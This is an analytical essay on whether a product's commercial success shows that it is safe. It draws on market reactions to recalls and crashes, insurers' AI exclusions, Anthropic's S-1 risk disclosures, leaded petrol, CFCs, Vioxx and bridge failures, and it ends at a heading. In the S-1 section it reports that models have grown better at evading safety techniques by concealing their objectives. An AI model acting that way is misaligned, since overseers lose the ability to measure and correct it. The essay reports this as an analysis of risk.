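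In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that when drugs and cars were recalled, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of replacing or repairing the products. Drug makers lost roughly 6% of their value. Competitors' shares fell too, perhaps because a recall makes people doubt similar products or expect tighter regulation. But when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and corrected errors in the data, they found little evidence of a significant effect on share prices.

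Airline crashes allow a sharper test because the airline is to blame for only some of them. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney used accident investigators' findings to separate those crashes from the rest. Airlines lost about 2% of their market value after crashes that were their fault and had no significant loss after the others. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damaged reputation. Investors apparently had a fair idea of who was to blame well before the official findings came out.

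*The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003), by Maloney and Harold Mulherin, examined how the stock market reacted to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. By the end of that day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen nearly 12%, while those of the other three main shuttle contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, had fallen 2% to 3%. In June a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters. Thiokol had lost about $200 million in market value on the first day, which Maloney and Mulherin judged to be close to what the disaster eventually cost the company. They found no sign that insiders had been selling, and could not say exactly how the information had come to affect the share price.

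This is only one accident, and people remember it partly because investors picked the right company. Market evidence can also come late. Thiokol's share price fell only after seven people had died, although its own engineers had argued against the launch the night before.

Event studies are still good evidence that markets can discipline firms. A drug company that expects to lose 6% of its value in a recall has a reason to prevent one, even if its shares never fall. But if a product harms people slowly and nobody can prove the cause, the company's share price may not drop on any particular day. And when the price does drop, the size of the fall measures what investors expect the company to lose, which can be much less than its victims have lost.

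### What insurers' prices and refusals mean

Insurers have to judge a risk before the harm happens, and they lose money if they underestimate it. If an insurer charges $1 million for a policy that would pay out $100 million, it presumably thinks the chance of a full payout is below 1%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and compensate it for taking the risk. When the policy covers harm to third parties, the premium also reflects damage that customers could ignore.

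Insurers sometimes make products safer too. According to CSIS, American fire insurers in 1896 founded the body behind many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers later funded crash tests that influenced how manufacturers design cars. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why insurers may have more reason than their customers to pay for safety. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so a homeowner who counts only their own benefit will spend too little on it. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets much more of the benefit.

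Insurance promotes safety only if the insurer can see what its customers are doing. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that requiring firms to insure tends to make them more careful when insurers can observe their care, but weakens their incentive to be careful when insurers cannot. Cyber insurance seems to have had the second effect. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. So having insurance doesn't show that anyone has inspected a company properly.

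A refusal to insure is also hard to interpret. In 1957, for example, private insurers would cover American nuclear reactors for only $60 million per accident. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of that estimate. Victims of a larger accident would have had to rely on Congress for the rest. Electricity companies could therefore build reactors and sell power without paying for the worst risks.

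But the insurers' caution didn't prove that the reactors were dangerous. They had almost no accidents to learn from, and one bad accident could have ruined them. After the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, they paid out about $71 million. Congress has replaced most of the government's cover with a pool that every operator must pay into if one reactor has a very costly accident. The pool brings the total available to about $16 billion and gives each operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

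Insurers are deciding how to handle AI. Until recently most business policies didn't mention it, so they covered AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). There are also two narrower versions, one of which removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

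CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. Two days later, Rosanes reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. ISO has also been drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

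Past claims don't seem to be the main reason for this retreat. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as referring in October to "very limited claim activity to date". Doyle opposes broad exclusions, and Marsh earns money by arranging cover. But lawsuits involving generative AI are growing quickly, and insurers have little basis for estimating what they will cost. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

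Insurers also worry that many claims will arrive at once. Lyons imagines a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods, and one error leads to thousands of identical claims. An insurer normally protects itself by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but this protection disappears if they all depend on the same model, because a fault in it would cause losses for all of them at once.

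The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against nine standard criteria for whether the industry can insure a risk. According to CSIS, AI failed three outright, including the requirements that the largest possible loss be manageable and that the insurer know enough about what it is covering. In a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, most answers were based on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often didn't know whether their customers were using AI.

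So the exclusions are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but they count against the idea that its commercial success has shown it to be safe. Insurers are in the business of pricing risk from records of use, yet after several years of very rapid adoption, many still don't think they have the information to price AI's risks.

Some insurers offer cover after examining a particular system. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Such a policy is much better evidence of reliability than one that doesn't mention AI, because the insurer has chosen a measurement and will lose money if the model falls short. It provides little evidence about failures that nobody measured, however, and the cover is small compared with claims, which already run into billions. CSIS puts the upper limits of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50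 million per customer, and cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

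Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own ability to detect a problem. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Because Anthropic uses the models to write a growing share of its code and to do some of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that the company expects its success to depend on building the most capable models, and accepts that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. If they do, the growth that shareholders want could make the models' safety harder to assess.

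Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to insure against the consequences. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Nolan quotes a broader warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Anthropic might therefore have the problem Shavell describes.

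However, the warnings do not measure the risk, because companies have a legal incentive to list anything that could go wrong. Shareholders may sue over a danger left out, so a cautious lawyer would probably include a catastrophe whether its probability were one in ten or one in ten thousand. The statement about measuring alignment deserves more weight, since it describes a specific change that Anthropic is well placed to observe and has little commercial reason to advertise.

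Critics think Anthropic's IPO prospectus understates the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it considers harms only as potential costs to Anthropic, and proposes a separate statement of the risks to the public. The prospectus leaves out other harms because its purpose is to inform potential investors.

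Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count. They may believe a catastrophe is very unlikely, but they could value the company highly even if they thought one was likely, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose a company will be worth $2 trillion if all goes well, but there is a 10% chance that its product will instead cause a disaster that makes the shares worthless and costs everyone else $50 trillion. Investors who care only about the average return will value the company at $1.8 trillion, although the expected harm to outsiders is $5 trillion. Now suppose a slower release would halve the chance of disaster but reduce the company's value in the good case to $1.8 trillion. The expected harm to outsiders would fall by $2.5 trillion, but the company's value would also fall, to $1.71 trillion. Anyone who used the share price to measure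 safety would conclude that the slower release was more dangerous.

These figures leave out some things that might restrain a real company. Many shareholders are invested across the whole economy through pension funds, so a disaster would also damage their other investments. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders could choose the slower release even if the share price fell. But outsiders would then have to rely on the founders' judgement, which the share price doesn't measure.

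Share prices may contain almost no information about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put that risk at between 10% and 25%. Even an investor who agreed might not pay less for Anthropic's shares, because government bonds and shares in supermarkets would also be worthless if humanity died out.

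## Products whose harm was delayed or fell on others

Leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons and the painkiller rofecoxib all sold extremely well and did what their buyers wanted. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons mostly harmed people who had no say in the purchase. Rofecoxib harmed the patients who took it, but neither they nor their doctors could recognise the harm. In each case, measurements that no customer could have made revealed the damage.

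### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted to build higher-compression engines, which get more work out of each gallon of fuel. These engines knocked on ordinary petrol because some of the fuel ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which avoided the word "lead". Distributors supplied about 300 million gallons in the next 27 months.

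Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, reports that in 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that GM had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

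In October 1924, five workers died and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. At least six more workers had died at two other plants. The companies answered that these men had handled the concentrated liquid, whereas motorists bought it heavily diluted. The distinction was reasonable, but it didn't show whether breathing exhaust for years was safe.

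The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told the delegates that no federal law would let his agency stop shipments of the additive between states, even if it proved harmful. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, then offered public use as evidence of safety, saying that 27 months should have been long enough for some poisonings to appear and that none had. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week earlier he had told the Public Health Service privately that he sympathised with an official who wanted the public to stop using lead, but feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

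Hayhurst's argument was sound for fast poisoning. If leaded petrol had harmed motorists as quickly as the concentrate harmed factory workers, the harm would almost certainly have shown up over 300 million gallons. But if lead built up slowly and did subtle damage, the first 27 months would have looked much the same as if it were harmless, so the likelihood ratio for that kind of harm was close to one. At the same meeting, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

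Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who spoke for the leaded gasoline industry, wanted critics to prove harm. He argued that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions rather than facts. This rule works only if somebody independent is looking for the facts. By Needleman and Gee's account, Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the research on the additive for the next 40 years.

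Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reported the committee's study of 252 men. The examining doctors did not know which men had worked with leaded petrol. The 77 men who drove on leaded petrol excreted about as much lead as the 36 who drove on ordinary petrol. Among garage workers and others who handled fuel, 15% of those who worked with leaded petrol excreted more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with 6% of those who did not. None of them had recognisable lead poisoning.

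In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, as long as its sale and use were regulated. It also wrote that its negative result held only for about two years of exposure. Longer experience might show that even small amounts of lead stored in the body caused poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee wanted Congress to fund further research, but the Public Health Service never carried it out. The study included only adult men, although children were most at risk.

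Ethyl resumed sales, and by the late 1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained its lead additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the additive, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. A decade of sales had greatly increased people's exposure to lead but produced hardly any new evidence about its effects, because no independent researchers were measuring them.

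Wide adoption also made the harm harder to find. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. He concluded that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless at those levels. But comparing people with one another can hide most of a poison's effects if everyone has absorbed some of it.

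Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake through his work on the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he developed unusually clean methods. He later used them on ancient human remains and on Greenland ice, whose layers preserve a record of the air. In 1965 he argued that the amount of lead typical in modern people was not natural. He and his colleagues put it at about 600 times the pre-industrial level. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

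Patterson had shown that exposure was enormous, but not how much harm it did. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study based on the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children, which preserve a record of the lead a child has absorbed. Children with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower on average. Parents could hardly have noticed this, since they could not know how their child would have scored without the lead.

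A loss of five IQ points matters much more across a whole population than in one person. IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and 2.3% above 130. If everybody's score fell by five points, the share below 70 would rise to 4.8% and the share above 130 would fall to 1.0%. The number of people with severe difficulties would roughly double, but no individual case could be traced to petrol.

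Needleman was a party to this dispute, and the industry fiercely attacked his work. But later research supported him, finding effects at blood lead levels far below those doctors had once considered safe. The decline of leaded petrol also tested the link between petrol and blood lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

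The phase-out of leaded petrol began partly for a commercial reason. In 1970 GM announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruined the platinum inside them. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to reduce lead in petrol for health reasons, which Ethyl and DuPont fought in court until 1976. Leaded petrol was off the US market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

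### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), this time to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous or flammable gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. CFCs didn't burn and were barely toxic. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

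CFCs, sold under brand names such as Freon, were a great commercial success. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, and later in aerosol cans and foam. Decades of ordinary use confirmed that they were much safer for customers than the gases they replaced, so it would have been correct to infer from their success that they would not poison people in their kitchens.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use but also caused the trouble, because once they escape they can stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them over the Atlantic, far from where anybody had used them, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. They were indeed harmless to breathe at those concentrations.

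In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the molecules would eventually go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Ozone absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. The victims would include people who had never owned a refrigerator, and no doctor could trace a particular cancer to a leaking refrigerator.

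Molina and Rowland reached this conclusion from laboratory chemistry and CFC production figures, not from any record of accidents. Manufacturers objected that nobody had observed the damage. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. Meanwhile, forecasts of ozone loss fell, and by 1984 the US National Research Council expected an eventual loss of only 2% to 4%.

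The following year, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. They could detect the change because the survey had measured ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. The scientists who had correctly predicted the danger had not predicted that it would first become severe over Antarctica, because their forecasts left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that make chlorine far more destructive there.

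Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and almost six decades after Midgley's demonstration. The treaty initially required cuts in CFC production, and later amendments required a phase-out. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that acting from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the treaty, but they give some idea of how much harm a product can do while still satisfying its customers.

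### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows why patients may not notice that a drug is hurting them, even though they usually have more reason to notice than anyone else. Merck designed it to treat arthritis without the stomach damage that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people used it in the next five years. Merck's sales of the drug reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

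Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious damage to the digestive system, which was the benefit patients were paying for. But *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports that 18 of the 4,047 patients on rofecoxib had non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen.

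The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent almost four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few cases, though, chance could have exaggerated the difference.

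Merck defended rofecoxib more with trial results than with its sales. In May 2001 the company called the drug's cardiovascular safety favourable, a claim the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later said was incomprehensible given the results of the VIGOR trial. The FDA had received those results in June 2000, but the label did not carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Doctors continued to prescribe the drug, and little they saw in their own patients would have given them reason to stop.

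Another Merck trial, APPROVe, confirmed that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, although it was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. In the trial, 1,287 people took rofecoxib and 1,299 took a placebo. The rofecoxib group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots, compared with 26 in the placebo group, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The yearly rate was about 1.5 events per 100 patients on rofecoxib and 0.8 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

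### Why doctors could not see the harm

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients who each have a 1% chance of a heart attack in the coming year, and gives them all a drug that doubles the risk. The doctor should expect two heart attacks instead of one. But even without the drug, there is a 26% chance of two or more, and with the drug there is a 40% chance of one or none.

If the doctor sees exactly two heart attacks, the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug being harmful is only about 1.5. A doctor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the drug was harmful should raise that estimate to 60%. Most doctors would raise their estimate by less, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and each one has many other possible explanations. A trial would need about 2,300 patients on the drug and another 2,300 on a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled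 risk within a year.

People can notice a much smaller risk if the disease is otherwise rare. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 40 million people against swine flu. Within months, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an uncommon neurological disease, and the government suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner give the rate in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* as one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among everyone else. In APPROVe, rofecoxib caused about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients over the whole trial. This risk was more than a thousand times that of the vaccine, but it took years longer to establish because the extra events looked like ordinary heart disease.

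Reporting systems for side effects have the same weakness, since they depend on somebody suspecting the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of serious adverse reactions go unreported, so they tested whether British medical records could have revealed the problem sooner. In one test, they took patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and compared their use of rofecoxib in the three months beforehand with their use in earlier periods. Because they compared each patient only with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as genes, could not distort the result.

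This method detected the risk within two years of rofecoxib's launch in Britain. A more conventional comparison between patients took three years. Both used records that existed only because so many people had taken the drug, so commercial success produced the necessary evidence, but somebody still had to analyse it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which drug and which diseases to examine, whereas a system that searched every combination of drug and disease would raise many false alarms. Their two methods gave very different estimates of the increase in risk, 83% and 18%.

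Estimates of the total harm vary even more. Moslemzadeh and colleagues apply APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users and get a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. This is probably much too high, because it assumes that all users had the same extra risk as the trial's patients, who took the drug for much longer than many ordinary patients did. In their own British data, the risk was clearly higher only after three months of continuous use. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by David Graham and colleagues that as many as 120,000 Americans may have had heart attacks or similar events because of the drug, and that between 40,000 and 60,000 of them died. Even a tenth of that would be a very large harm for satisfied customers and their doctors to miss.

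### The problem of choosing notorious cases

The three cases prove that a product can sell well for years while causing serious harm, and they show how that happens. But historians tell these stories because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often successful products are dangerous.

The European Environment Agency's "Late lessons" reports, published in 2001 and 2013, are the best-known collections of such cases, and they have the same limitation. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first report, explains that the editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning appeared. That question makes sense only for products and activities that someone already believes were harmful. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors also asked authors to judge past decisions by the spirit of the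 times and not with hindsight. This makes the criticism of individual officials fairer, but it doesn't make the cases more representative.

The editors also looked for false alarms, meaning government precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but found none convincing enough to include. For the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. Only four cases met this standard: the swine flu programme, an American response to a maize disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and restrictions on irradiated food.

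Of the other cases, Hansen and Tickner classified 28 as real risks, including damage to the ozone layer, which some critics still dismissed in 1994. They thought the evidence was unsettled in another 32. They concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

The review is good evidence that people often call a warning false when it isn't, but much weaker evidence about how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner did not take a random sample. Most of their examples came from a few books and articles by people complaining about overregulation. They also excluded 11 alarms because no regulator had acted on them, including the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents. An estimate of how far to trust alarms about popular products should include that claim. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge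 that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently.

Saccharin is a counterexample to leaded petrol. People had been using it for decades when studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required warning labels. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to humans. Consumers who trusted long experience were right and the laboratory warning was misleading, although their experience alone could not have ruled out a small increase in a disease that also has other causes.

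Researchers would have to draw a fair sample from products rather than from disasters. They could list every product of a certain kind that companies launched in a given period, including those that sold badly, and look equally hard for harm from each over the same number of years. This would give them the two success rates needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, 900 are safe and 100 have a hidden fault. Of these, 270 of the safe products and 27 of the faulty ones succeed. Critics could accurately point to the 27 successful products that caused harm, and defenders could accurately reply that 91% of the successful products were safe. But buyers would learn almost nothing about a product's safety from its success, because 90% of all the products were safe to begin with.

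Medicines come closest to providing such a sample, because regulators keep lists of every drug they approve. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed. That is reassuring about the typical new drug, but the figure leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on sale with a warning, and it doesn't compare drugs that sold well with those that sold badly. Drugs also have to pass trials before anyone can sell them, so their record is weak evidence about products that face no such test.

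Even a complete list of industrial chemicals would not show which ones are safe. Some laws exempted older chemicals from testing because they were already on sale, so a chemical with no known harms may be safe or may never have been studied properly.

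## Designs that worked until they were enlarged

Unlike leaded petrol, which was harmful from the start, some products were safe at first and became dangerous when engineers made them larger or used them in new conditions. Their early success was good evidence that the early versions were safe, but people wrongly applied it to the later ones.

In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski recalls that Galileo opened *Two New Sciences* with stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously, even though their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones that held together.

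Geometry explains why this can happen. If a builder doubles every dimension of a stone column, its weight increases eightfold but the area of its base increases only fourfold, so each square inch of the base carries twice as much. For a column of height L,

stress from its own weight ∝ L³ ÷ L² = L

A stone column whose own weight uses 5% of the stone's strength would use 50% at ten times the size. At twenty times the size, it would be about to crush itself. Small columns could stand for centuries without revealing this limit, because none of them comes close to it.

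### Bridges that outgrew their design rules

In 1977 Paul Sibly and his thesis adviser, A. C. Walker, published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to Brady in *The 30 year failure cycle*, they found that several famous collapses involved well-established types of bridge designed by accepted methods. The cause was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that had hardly mattered in the early examples grew with scale until it brought a bridge down.

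An early case was Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee, which used cast-iron girders joined end to end. Its span of nearly 100 feet was the longest of its type. An inspector passed it in 1846, although he disliked the design. Petroski (*American Scientist*, 2004) quotes the historian James Sutherland as saying that the inspector virtually admitted he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. According to Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse*, the bridge also survived a public test in which three linked trains crossed it.

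The Dee bridge collapsed in May 1847, after workers added five inches of ballast to the deck. Its girders twisted sideways, which long, slender beams can do under a much smaller load than it takes to make a short, stout beam sag. Civil Engineering Magazine's *Success Syndrome* (1994) notes that the design was also less rigid than its predecessors and had a lower factor of safety (strength divided by expected load), no doubt because the earlier bridges had done so well.

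The design of the Tay Bridge in Scotland made too little allowance for wind. Wind matters little to a low, heavy bridge, but it has more leverage to tip girders over the higher they stand. In a storm in December 1879, the bridge's highest and longest girders fell into the river with a train carrying 75 passengers. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force that may have been barely a fifth of the force that night.

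The Tay fits the theory less well than the other cases. Petroski points out that none of its individual spans exceeded what engineers had already built. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", and a later study of photographs of the wreckage suggested that passing trains had been loosening and cracking its joints. A bridge of the same size might have survived with better workmanship.

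Engineers lengthened the main span of the Quebec Bridge, a cantilever, from 1,600 feet to a record 1,800 without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. In a cantilever bridge, this weight compresses the lower members, which can buckle, bowing sideways and giving way before the steel is crushed. A slender strut that is twice as long as another but no thicker buckles under a quarter of the load. The members of smaller bridges had been short and stout enough that engineers could worry less about buckling. The Quebec Bridge's lower members buckled during construction in 1907, and 75 of the 86 workers on it died.

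The Quebec Bridge's consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, turned down money for tests, saying there was no time. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that he and the builders were confident that theory alone could predict how the bridge would behave. Engineers tested one-third scale copies of its members only after the bridge had fallen.

A 42-mile-an-hour wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Leon Moisseiff had designed it to be more slender than other suspension bridges, though it was not the longest of its day. By Brady's figures, its length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington.

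Moisseiff had allowed for a steady wind pushing on the deck. But when a deck this light and flexible twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the changed flow twisted it further. With each swing, the deck took in more energy from the wind than the structure could lose. This effect had been negligible in most earlier large bridges because their heavy, stiff decks hardly moved.

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had wrecked and added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to his own. These worked so well that by the 1900s designers had largely stopped thinking about wind making bridges move, and they gradually left the trusses and cables out. Because the bridges had a good record, people came to believe they could do without the precautions that the record depended on. When several slender bridges began to sway in the 1930s,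 engineers added cables to them but could not agree where the cables should go.

### A collapse every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker singled out collapses in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and around 1970, each about 30 years after the last. They suggested that this might be long enough for engineers to forget what the previous generation had known about the limits of a design, but they offered the timing as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

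Five dates are far too few to establish that the accidents follow a regular pattern. If someone picked three dates at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that all four gaps would be at least 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. But Sibly and Walker chose from a large collection of accidents. Even 20 candidates for the three middle places would give 1,140 possible sets, and about one of those would be this regular by chance. The pattern may still be real, since they chose their cases for their causes and not their dates.

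The pattern has a poor record as a forecast, and Petroski applied it so flexibly that it is hard to prove wrong. In 1993 he predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by 2004. Petroski then argued that two new footbridges fulfilled the prediction, although neither fell down. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London closed after three days in 2000. After a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* (2007), that it "might still be in the range". He later decided that undersized steel plates had caused the collapse and that it didn't belong to the pattern.

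The footbridges are much better evidence for the mechanism than for the timing. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had safely ignored this on stiffer footbridges. The new ones had a natural sideways rhythm close to that of people's steps. Once the deck began to sway, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to expose such problems, but the test did not reveal this one.

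### The Comet

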